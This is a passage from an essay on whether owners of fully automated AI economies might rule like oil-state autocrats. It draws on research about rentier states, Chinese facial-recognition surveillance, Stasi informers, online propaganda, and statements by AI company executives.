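The Company also had support in Parliament. According to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned its shares or received payments from it. Parliament still attached conditions to the loan in 1773, put the Company's political decisions under a government board in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped its commercial business in 1833. Members who owned shares may have slowed these changes, but the Company could not simply refuse them because it depended on Britain for its charter, loans and naval protection.

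By then the East India Company, a private corporation, governed much of India on behalf of the British state. Its rule ended after its own soldiers revolted. Most of them were Indian, and in 1857 a large part of its Bengal army mutinied. Civilians joined the rebellion in many places, and British troops and loyal Indian regiments took more than a year to defeat it. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. If the Company's army had consisted of obedient machines, the mutiny could not have happened, and the British government would have found it much harder to take India from the Company.

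## Oil states: rulers whose income does not depend on workers

The East India Company needed Bengal's peasants to grow the crops it taxed. In the early twentieth century the rulers of Kuwait depended on their subjects too, because much of their money came from merchants who traded pearls and imported goods. In 1938 the merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, although he dissolved it within months. After Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, its rulers no longer needed the merchants' money, and the merchants lost much of their political influence.

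Political scientists call these oil states rentier states. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes a common definition with three conditions: foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it. The owner of a fully automated economy would meet at least the last two conditions, and would not have to persuade anyone to work or pay taxes. Oil revenue is the closest existing parallel to that owner's income, which is why the idea of an "intelligence curse" borrows from oil states.

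Oil money could protect a ruler by keeping taxes low, since people who pay little tax may be less inclined to demand a say in government. The ruler can also use the money to buy support with jobs and services, put independent groups on the state payroll, or hire more police. And an economy that grows by pumping oil may never produce the educated, specialized workforce that has made other populations harder to rule.

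### Whether oil keeps rulers in power

Ross tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. His model predicts a country's score from its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, after allowing for its income, religion, earlier score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowers the predicted score by about 0.035. For a country like Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP in 1995, this lowers the predicted score by roughly 1.5 points.

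Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. That fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them or to private traders.

Ross was less successful at explaining how oil does this. When he added a measure of how much governments relied on personal and business taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government consumption reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. Low taxes, patronage and armies may all contribute, but these rough tests leave most of the effect unexplained.

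A bigger problem is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself over time, a result he reports in a footnote. This matters because Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it had oil, so someone comparing it with Sweden could easily attribute to oil a difference that is much older.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on that objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). In data going back to 1800, they found no sign that countries became less democratic as their oil income rose. They also looked individually at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Eight fitted the idea of a resource curse, 19 showed the opposite pattern, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

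Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil helps rulers by giving them money, data from before this shift are a weak test of the theory.

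The yearly chance of a transition to democracy changed accordingly:

| Period | Countries with less or no oil | Major oil producers (over $500 per person a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, the chance of a transition within 20 years would be about 51% without much oil and 14% with a lot of it.

Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states only by their own past. Many of them became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so much faster, so oil may still have held them back.

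Their case has weaknesses too. They chose a break around 1980 with hindsight, and they admit that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause. The effect is also small compared with other factors, since by their own calculation oil income explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984.

Other researchers have relied on geology, because rulers can't decide where oil forms. In *More oil, less democracy*, Tsui (2011) compared countries before and after their main oil discoveries. In non-democracies, finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq has, left the democracy score about 15 percentage points below trend three decades later, or almost 20 according to Tsui's journal article. The effect was larger where oil was cheap to extract, and almost nonexistent in countries that were already democratic. The results were less precise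 when Tsui measured oil per person, which may mean that rulers care more about the total amount of oil than about how many people could share it.

Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, estimated the effects of oil production using the location of the sedimentary basins in which oil can form. He found that oil production impedes democracy, increases corruption and weakens the state's ability to raise taxes. But it also raised GDP per person, and he found no evidence that it led to more armed conflict, coup attempts or political purges.

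Latin America is an exception. According to research by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without.

Oil income has probably helped existing autocrats stay in power, at least since governments began to collect most of it. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. If income from automation has similar effects, who controls the government when it arrives may matter more than the income itself.

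### Where the money went in Brazil

A government that receives oil money may announce generous spending without delivering much. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) studied this in Brazil, where towns receive royalties from oilfields off their coast. The rigs are far out at sea and have little effect on local business, so the oil changes little except the town's budget. Caselli and Michaels compared 31 coastal areas with offshore oil to 156 without it.

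Brazilian towns reported spending about 18% of additional oil revenue on housing and urban development, 14% on education, 13% on transport, 10% on health and 5% on payments to households. But Caselli and Michaels found no overall improvement in housing, roads, water or sewerage, and no increase in welfare payments. An extra million reais (Brazil's currency) of revenue in 2000 was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms by 2005, but this association disappeared when they looked at changes over time.

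Average household income did not measurably rise. The poorest fifth of households gained about 10 centavos per person for each real of oil revenue per person. If the towns had handed out the money equally, everyone would have gained a full real.

The most likely explanation is that officials stole much of the money or spent it on re-election. In 2008, senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, faced accusations of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. However, the evidence of theft is circumstantial, and the statistical results depend heavily on two areas with exceptionally large revenues. Inside Climate News' "Where's the Money Going?" later described poor sanitation, healthcare and schools in Campos and in another oil-rich town, Presidente Kennedy.

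These mayors had to win elections, but the vote alone did not protect the public, perhaps partly because voters did not know how much oil money their towns received. In a 2004 survey in Campos, 66% of respondents underestimated the town's oil income and only 15% overestimated it. People who lived on payments from an AI owner would also have difficulty knowing how much money the owner had if they could not see the accounts.

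### How Gulf rulers and Norway have used their oil income

In early 2011, protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia responded by announcing about $130 billion of new spending. It included 500,000 homes, bonuses for public employees, an unemployment benefit and 60,000 jobs at the Interior Ministry, which then ran the police. Payments that rise with unrest are a sign of social control, and many of the new jobs were in security. Saudi troops also went to neighbouring Bahrain to support its monarchy against mass protests.

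The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, did much the same. It raised the pay of some federal employees by up to 100%, and in 2013 a court convicted 69 people of plotting to seize power. Some of them had signed a petition for an elected parliament.

Both governments were also investing heavily in growth. In 2016 Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, launched a programme to make the country less dependent on oil. By the end of 2024 Saudi Arabia's main investment fund managed more than $900 billion and had invested in tourism, electric cars, sport and a new desert city called Neom. Planners have since scaled back the most ambitious parts of Neom. In the Emirates, about three quarters of the economy now comes from activities other than oil production. Some oil income is already going into the AI industry. MGX, an investment company backed by the government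 of Abu Dhabi, bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024.

The Saudi programme came with more control over potential opponents. Mohammed bin Salman has been willing to change the economy and social customs very quickly, but not to let anyone else decide how. In November 2017 the authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in a luxury hotel in Riyadh, and said they expected to recover more than $100 billion in settlements. Women gained the right to drive in June 2018, a few weeks after the government arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. Saudi military spending was about 7% of GDP in 2024, over three times Norway's share.

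Even this ruler found it hard to withdraw benefits. The government cut public employees' allowances in September 2016 and restored them seven months later, amid discontent and calls for protests. But it introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and raised it to 15% in 2020 without giving taxpayers an elected parliament. Taxation evidently does not lead to representation when the ruler has other income and a strong police force.

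Norway's government deposits its oil income in a fund that invests only abroad. The fund was worth about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2024, or more than $300,000 for every inhabitant. On average, the government may spend only the fund's expected return, currently about 3% a year, and parliament decides how to spend it. The fund publishes its investments, and Norwegians continue to pay high taxes. Norway's fund is close to the sovereign wealth fund in Trammell and Ho's list of proposals.

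### Citizens and migrant workers

Gulf governments mostly support their citizens, while foreigners do much of the work. Foreigners make up about 40% of the population in Saudi Arabia and nearly 90% in the Emirates. Citizens often have public jobs, free healthcare and help with housing. Migrants on building sites and in private homes may earn a few hundred dollars a month. Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, their right to stay has depended on an employer, so a worker who complained could lose both their job and their residence. Several governments have loosened these rules, but few migrants can become citizens.

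Norway also employs many foreigners. They can join unions, vote in local elections after three years and eventually apply for citizenship. Both countries could afford either system, so the difference comes from political choices about membership and rights.

Life for a citizen of the Emirates already somewhat resembles a future in which machines do the work. The comparison is reassuring if AI owners would treat everyone else as citizens, but they might favour a much smaller group, as Venice's nobles did in 1297. Migrant workers in the Emirates can at least offer their labour, and employers have to pay enough to attract them. After full automation, people outside the favoured group would have no labour that employers needed.

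Rulers can also change who may stay in the country and who counts as a citizen. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before Iraq invaded in 1990. Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq, and within about a year of Kuwait's liberation most of these residents had fled or had to leave, including many who had lived there for decades. Since 2024, Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people.

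### Why Oman shared its oil income and Equatorial Guinea did not

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

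Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In Oman, a Marxist-led rebellion in the south threatened to spread and bring down the monarchy. In 1970 Sultan Qaboos deposed his father, who had spent very little on the population, and began building schools and clinics while his army fought the rebels. The ruler of an oil state can afford both welfare and soldiers, whereas a poorer ruler may have to choose between them.

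They also tested this explanation across many countries. In oil states that faced an organized movement trying to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements did not have this effect, probably because welfare is less likely to satisfy people who want their own country. In countries without oil, threats to the central government did not lead to more welfare either.

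The result supports the view that rulers who do not need workers will still share if they fear revolt. Oman's ruler expanded education, which weakens the idea that a frightened AI owner would pay out cash and close the schools. Schools can teach loyalty as well as the skills people need to organize.

Sharing a little oil wealth may be worse for a ruler than sharing none. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that transferring a small share can trigger conflict, while transferring a large share can prevent it. Direct payments to people were the most effective way to prevent conflict.

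Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, faced no comparable mass movement. In 1979 he overthrew his uncle, who had killed or driven into exile perhaps a third of the population. Moroccan soldiers guarded Obiang for many years.

The number of people who share the income also matters. At $75 a barrel, Nigeria's 2024 output of about 1.5 million barrels a day would bring in about $41 billion a year before costs, or about $180 for each of its roughly 230 million people. The Emirates produced about 3 million barrels a day and have roughly a million citizens, which gives about $80,000 per citizen at the same price. Nigeria's government could not make everyone rich from oil even if it stole nothing. If AI made output large enough, population would no longer limit how much an owner could give each person. But population does not explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, where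 income per person was about the same.

Foreign protection has helped both generous and brutal rulers. British officers and Iranian troops fought for the sultan of Oman. An American-led coalition restored Kuwait's ruling family in 1991, which the family's money alone could not have done. Outside protectors sometimes ask for something in return, and Kuwait held parliamentary elections in 1992 partly because of American pressure. The emir suspended parliament again in 2024.

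Norway differs from all of these because its voters could already remove the government when the oil arrived. Tsui points out that it had been a democracy for more than 70 years by then. Good institutions don't guarantee that a democracy will last, however. Venezuela was a democracy when it nationalized its oil in 1976, and its later presidents used oil money while they dismantled that democracy.

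### Where AI would differ from oil

Oil states need few workers, but those workers can be very powerful. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil income on the armed forces. In late 1978 oil workers joined the protests against him, and by January 1979 their strikes and the wider unrest had cut production by more than four million barrels a day. He left the country that month, and in February the army declared itself neutral. An owner with controllable machines would not depend on oil workers or soldiers.

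Rulers of oil states also need customers. Most of their income comes from countries where people work and pay for fuel, and those countries can impose sanctions or switch to other energy sources. AI companies similarly depend on customers while their income comes from subscriptions. An owner whose machines supplied everything the owner wanted would no longer need to sell anything, and would have one less reason to care whether outsiders had money to spend.

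An AI owner would also have different incentives to pursue growth. The prospect of falling demand for oil has pushed Gulf rulers to look for other income. AI would not run out, so its owner would not have to diversify to stay rich. But reinvestment would be far more profitable than it is for an oil state, because robots could build more robots. Gulf investment programmes are therefore weak evidence about how much growth an AI owner would want.

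Oil rulers have also never had to decide whether the whole world would progress or stand still. The sultan who ruled Oman until 1970 kept out much of modern life, but researchers elsewhere went on developing vaccines, aircraft and computers, which his son could buy as soon as he wanted them. If a sole owner of superintelligence stopped research everywhere, a successor who changed course would have no new technology to buy from elsewhere.

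## Surveillance and propaganda systems in use

Rulers of oil-rich states have mostly bought their technology from abroad, but China's government has also paid domestic companies to develop tools for controlling its population. Its agencies publish many of their contracts, so researchers can examine what they bought and what happened next. Much of the best evidence on whether social control works and how it affects growth therefore comes from China in the 2010s.

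### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a register of nearly three million government contracts. The researchers searched the register for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies. In one of them, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

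Security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

However, a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, without one causing the other. To test whether unrest led to the purchases, the researchers used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no other obvious effect on whether police buy facial recognition. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for those that best predicted local unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. When the researchers counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect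 on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Finding out whether the technology reduced protest was harder. Agencies buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police already owned a lot of AI. In their simplest estimate, when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to protest, unrest rose by

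0.92 − 0.23 × A

standard deviations, where A is the amount of AI the local police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average amount, unrest rose by 0.92. One standard deviation more AI reduced this to 0.69, or by a quarter. Where the police had bought surveillance cameras as well, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, perhaps because nobody could watch all the footage.

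Although the weather is random, police did not buy AI in random places, so some other local policy might explain part of the result. But AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks did not reduce protest, so the reason is probably not that well-run places both buy technology and have fewer grievances. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version, it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it meets the threshold when the analysis allows for differences in population.

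Reducing unrest by a quarter could still change a ruler's decision about growth. In the earlier example, a ruler with logarithmic utility needed growth of 44% a year to accept a higher risk of losing power. If surveillance removed a quarter of that extra risk, the required rate would fall to about 30%. But most local protests in China don't threaten the government, and nobody knows whether facial recognition would work as well against a serious attempt to overthrow the government.

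### How police contracts affected innovation

The rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model block technology that makes them easier to remove, and they would have strong reason to fund technology that helps them stay in power. In China, some of the money spent on such technology led to products for ordinary customers.

Beraja and colleagues counted the software that each company registered with the government. Companies whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more products within two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

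Any government contract brings money and useful connections, so the researchers also made a stricter comparison, with companies whose first contract in such a prefecture came from an agency outside the security services. Police contracts led to four to ten more products than those contracts did, depending on the method, although the lowest estimate could easily be due to chance. Police contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting.

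The probable reason is that police have enormous collections of faces and video, and a company that uses them to improve its software can then use the improved software in a shopping centre. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer. However, the study covers only facial recognition, so it cannot show whether the industry drew engineers and money away from other fields. A count of software products is also a poor measure of economic growth, and Beraja and colleagues do not argue that China's success in AI is mainly due to repression.

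This study is still the best evidence that growth and social control can reinforce each other. The government had data and the companies had engineers, and each needed what the other had. The owner of a superintelligence would already have both, and more recordings of faces would hardly help it design a fusion reactor. So the study is fairly good evidence that an owner could watch everyone without giving up innovation, but weaker evidence that surveillance would make that owner's economy grow faster.

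### Whether surveillance replaces generosity

Rulers can also prevent protest by spending money on clinics, pensions and schools. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that they do this partly because they don't know who their most determined opponents are. Protests need a few radicals to organize them and many moderates to join, so a ruler who cannot tell the two apart can at least win over the moderates with these services. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, it becomes cheaper to arrest them.

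China's police introduced a surveillance system called the Golden Shield at different times in different places, which allowed Xu to compare those places. Its first phase linked population records to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip.

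About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, ahead of roughly 280 others. Security spending in their counties then rose by 4% to 12% more than elsewhere. Police later began adding networks of street cameras. In counties that received them early, police arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than in other counties. The average was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. The difference had disappeared by 2017, and Xu suggests that police may have already jailed most active dissidents, or that the rest had learned to hide.

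In the places that finished the first phase early, county governments spent about 29 million yuan more on security than expected from the trend elsewhere, and about 31 million yuan less on welfare. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was more than 1.5 times the increase in security spending, so moving money to security cannot account for all of it.

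This evidence is weaker than the evidence on arrests. The street cameras had no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren. Hospital beds fell by about 2% relative to other counties. The largest declines were in harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops, which Xu uses as a proxy for government support to farmers, but harvests could also have fallen behind because the counties with cameras were becoming more urban.

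If Xu is right, better surveillance could reverse what Eibl and Hertog describe in Oman, where fear of revolution led a ruler to share his oil income. But the savings would matter much less to an owner with a vast automated economy than they did to Chinese counties.

### The economic damage from East Germany's informers

Surveillance can also make people poorer by destroying trust. In the 1980s about 1% of East Germans worked as unofficial informers for the Stasi, the secret police. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

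*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures how Stasi surveillance affected people after Germany reunified in 1990. The Stasi's district offices decided how many informers to recruit, so the number could change sharply at a district border. The central government in East Berlin decided almost everything else. The paper compares counties on either side of these borders, which were otherwise fairly similar.

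Increasing the number of informers by one standard deviation, which is over a third of the average number, lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. The increase also reduced their monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, or about five days a year. People from heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed.

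Education seems to explain much of the economic damage. People who distrust institutions may see less point in studying for a career that depends on them. But the Stasi also kept critics of the system out of universities, according to *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a summary from ZEW, the German institute where one of the researchers worked. Some of the damage may therefore come from punishment rather than distrust. ZEW adds that the effects have weakened with each generation.

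These results don't necessarily contradict the Chinese ones, because the studies measure different things. Beraja and colleagues followed the companies that sold surveillance, while Lichter and colleagues followed the people who lived under it. A government could have a thriving surveillance industry and still damage the rest of the economy. Cameras may also harm trust less than informers do, because they don't require anyone to betray a friend.

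The damage would hardly matter to the owner of a fully automated economy. East Germany needed its citizens to study, cooperate and start work on time. An owner whose machines did the work could make everyone distrust each other without losing much income, and might even prefer it, because distrust makes it harder for people to organize.

### Distraction and censorship

Governments have also tried to keep people from wanting to protest. For years, journalists and academics believed that the Chinese government paid up to two million people to argue with its critics online. These commenters were known as the "50 cent party", after the fee they supposedly received for each post.

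In 2014 an anonymous blogger published the emails of a propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from these emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). More than 99% came from government offices, including the sports and tax bureaus. The researchers found no sign that anyone received 50 cents, or any other fee, for writing them.

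Hardly any of the posts were argumentative. About 80% were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes, and another 14% offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions. The researchers worried that staff might have reported only their most cheerful work to the propaganda office, so they collected another 167,977 posts directly from the same people's social media accounts. Cheerleading was still the largest category, at 51%, and only 6% were argumentative.

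The posts came in bursts. After deadly riots in the western region of Xinjiang in 2013, staff in Zhanggong wrote hundreds of posts in one evening about local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". More than 18,000 posts appeared around the spring festival when families honour their dead and some people also remember those killed in Tiananmen Square in 1989. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to change the subject whenever people might gather and protest. They estimate that officials across China wrote about 448 million such posts a year.

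That total extrapolates from one district to the whole country. The study also measures what officials wrote, not whether it distracted anyone. But it shows that a government with years of experience chose to use its staff to distract people rather than debate them.

Distraction is easier if few people are looking for forbidden news. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), an experiment with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They gave some of the students 18 months of free access to a tool that bypassed China's internet censorship. Nearly half did not use it, and almost none of the students who used it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

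Chen and Yang then paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about articles on those sites. Many kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned more about politics and became more pessimistic about China's economy and less trusting of its government. So most students had skipped uncensored news because they did not know it was worth their time, not because they were indifferent to it. They passed on only a little of what they learned to their roommates.

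This kind of censorship costs the government little because it works as long as most people never try to get around it. It is also fragile, since a few months of encouragement changed what students read and believed. An owner who relied on it would have to stop anyone else from offering such encouragement. Students at elite universities may be unusual, and other people might have been more or less curious.

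### What language models have added

The officials in Zhanggong wrote their posts themselves. By 2025 a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could have written 448 million posts of 100 tokens each for about $450,000, at $10 per million tokens of output. That is about a tenth of a cent per post, and the model could write a different post for each reader.

Automated propaganda is already in use, but researchers have rarely been able to measure its effect on readers. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues measured it for a website with links to Russia. After the site began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles, it published more than twice as many a day and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones.

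In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations changed people's opinions more than a written message did. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models made a great many factual claims, and more of their claims were false than those of less persuasive models.

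The participants had agreed to talk with a machine about politics, but outside an experiment most people can close the chat window. The students in Chen and Yang's study ignored information that was free and easy to reach. An owner who controlled the assistant that people used for work, shopping and medical advice would get their attention more easily, because the assistant could include political messages in the help they asked for.

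*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compared how Chinese and American models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. Two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, refused to answer about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. A fluent but incomplete answer can be harder to get around than a blocked website, because the reader may not realize that anything is missing.

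Censors can also use language models to find posts that keyword filters miss, because the models can often understand jokes and historical allusions. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a system that would flag posts on sensitive subjects such as corrupt police, rural poverty and Taiwan. Some entries were only a few months old. Nobody has established who built the system or how well it worked.

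OpenAI found evidence of similar monitoring outside China. In February 2025 it banned users who had asked ChatGPT for help with code and sales pitches for a tool that searched Western social media for protests against the Chinese government. The tool itself seemed to run on a version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. Even if an AI company refuses a surveillance customer, it cannot take back a model the customer already has.

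### Who uses these systems and who sells them

Democracies use many of the same tools, usually against suspected criminals or foreigners. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition to scan more than three million faces in public places. The system produced about 2,000 alerts, ten of which the police counted as false, and led to 962 arrests. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would increase the number of vans with this equipment in England and Wales from ten to 50. The arrests show that the technology can find wanted people, but not whether it reduces crime.

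In 2025, American immigration officers began using a phone app that tries to identify people from a photograph of their face. That year, the software company Palantir received a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help the immigration service choose and track people for deportation. According to the news site Axios, the State Department also started using AI to find foreign students whose social media appeared to support Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. Courts, journalists and elections can restrict such programmes, but they protect citizens better than they protect foreigners.

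Surveillance does not always deter people, and identifying everyone in a crowd is of little use to a government that cannot punish them all. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify anyone who took part. Police banned the march in Budapest that June, and well over 100,000 people went anyway. The police then announced that they would not penalize the participants.

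Iran has used cameras, drones and a reporting app to identify women who do not cover their hair, according to a United Nations inquiry in 2025. When protests spread across the country in January 2026, the government shut down the internet and security forces killed thousands of people. Surveillance had not prevented the uprising, and the government still depended on its security forces.

The suppliers come from many countries. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision sell cameras and city-wide systems around the world, and Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by the Chinese companies in their study. The records they used also include a German company that sold security equipment to China and an Israeli one that supplied Brazil's federal police. American technology helped build China's own system. Xu cites lawsuits by Chinese dissidents over the Golden Shield's use of Cisco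 networking equipment, and a 2025 Associated Press investigation found that several large American companies had sold surveillance technology to Chinese police.

Pakistan built its surveillance system with technology from several countries. In *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International traced the country's internet firewall to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, with components from American and French firms. A separate system for intercepting phone calls and messages used German technology. Amnesty estimated that this second system could monitor at least four million phones at a time.

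A government that loses one supplier can often find another, so one country's restrictions do not achieve much. Competition among suppliers also gives governments some independence from the companies they buy from. If advanced AI had only one owner, every government that wanted the best surveillance would have to get it from that owner, who could use it to watch those governments too.

### Errors, staff and rivals

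Present surveillance systems make mistakes, and even a small error rate produces many false alarms when a government watches everyone. Suppose that 14,000 of China's 1.4 billion people are planning serious opposition, and that a system identifies 90% of them but also flags one in every thousand other people. It would flag 12,600 real opponents and about 1.4 million others, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be planning anything. Police would have to investigate everyone flagged, arrest them all or ignore most of the warnings.

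If a better system flagged only one innocent person in a million, the list would contain 12,600 opponents and 1,400 innocent people. A superintelligence might achieve something like this. The government could then control people much more tightly while they felt less watched. Most would never meet the police, but organized opposition would become almost impossible.

A system that made fewer errors would also need fewer staff. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. China's system still needed officers to make arrests and, at the time of the leak from Zhanggong, officials to write propaganda, but controllable AI could take over both jobs.

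The governments in these studies also have rivals. China's leaders compete with the United States in AI, which gives them a reason to support innovative companies, including those that don't sell surveillance technology. They still need their citizens to work, so they cannot frighten or imprison too many of them. A sole owner of superintelligence would have no rivals and would not need citizens to work. Once no opponent could hide from its surveillance, the owner would have little reason to improve it further, and the link between social control and innovation that Beraja and colleagues found might disappear.

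Outsiders would probably know much less about such a system than about China's surveillance and propaganda, which researchers learned about from published contracts, budgets, court cases and leaked emails. An owner who bought nothing and employed almost nobody would leave few records like these.

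## What today's AI owners say and do

AI companies leave many records when they sell shares, fight court cases and lobby politicians, and when their chief executives give long interviews about the future of humanity. Most of what the executives say also helps them raise money, hire staff or keep regulators away.

### What the executives say they want

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mostly promises growth. In the summer of 2026 he said on a podcast that "abundant intelligence" would bring incredible prosperity as long as it did not also bring "a weird power concentration", according to News Anyway. He described the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty" and said it would be very bad for a single company or government to control AI. In another interview that August, he objected to people who are so afraid of losing control of AI that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety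 (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries more about who gets powerful AI first. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes how a state could use AI for mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and armies of drones. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party doing this, but also about democracies and AI companies. He wants democracies to stay ahead, partly by keeping the best chips from autocracies, so he favours growth for some countries and limits on others.

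Mukunda reports that Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, has warned that society will not permit a future in which a handful of companies keep the gains from AI. This prediction about what the public will tolerate would no longer matter if the public lost the power to stop those companies.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, has come closest to praising social control. In September 2024 he told financial analysts that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because AI would constantly record and report what was happening. He was talking partly about supervising the police through body cameras. Oracle has since become one of OpenAI's main suppliers of data centres.

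Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, has thought hard about how to prevent such control. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched the blog of OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Ball worries that governments will stop needing people, and he considers the resulting concentration of power the largest long-run risk from AI. He thinks no amount of economic growth would make up for the loss of freedom.

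Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest, much as the American founders set one ambition against another. He opposes spreading AI as widely as possible, since anyone could then harm millions of people. One of his principles is that people should keep their autonomy even if that means somewhat less security and growth. Another is that when an AI system endangers bystanders or their property, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or organization, although people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He has not yet worked out what would enforce this, and he agrees with James Madison that "parchment barriers" are not enough. The essay states his own views, not OpenAI's, so it doesn't commit the company to anything.

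None of these people proposes stasis. Amodei has called for slower development, but as a way to make AI safer before it goes further.

### Spending on growth

The companies appear to spend their money overwhelmingly on growth. In a 2026 announcement that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also published, Anthropic listed several deals it had made within a few weeks. Amazon agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, and Google and Broadcom another five. Together that would use about as much electricity as ten large nuclear reactors produce. SpaceX agreed to provide chips in two more data centres.

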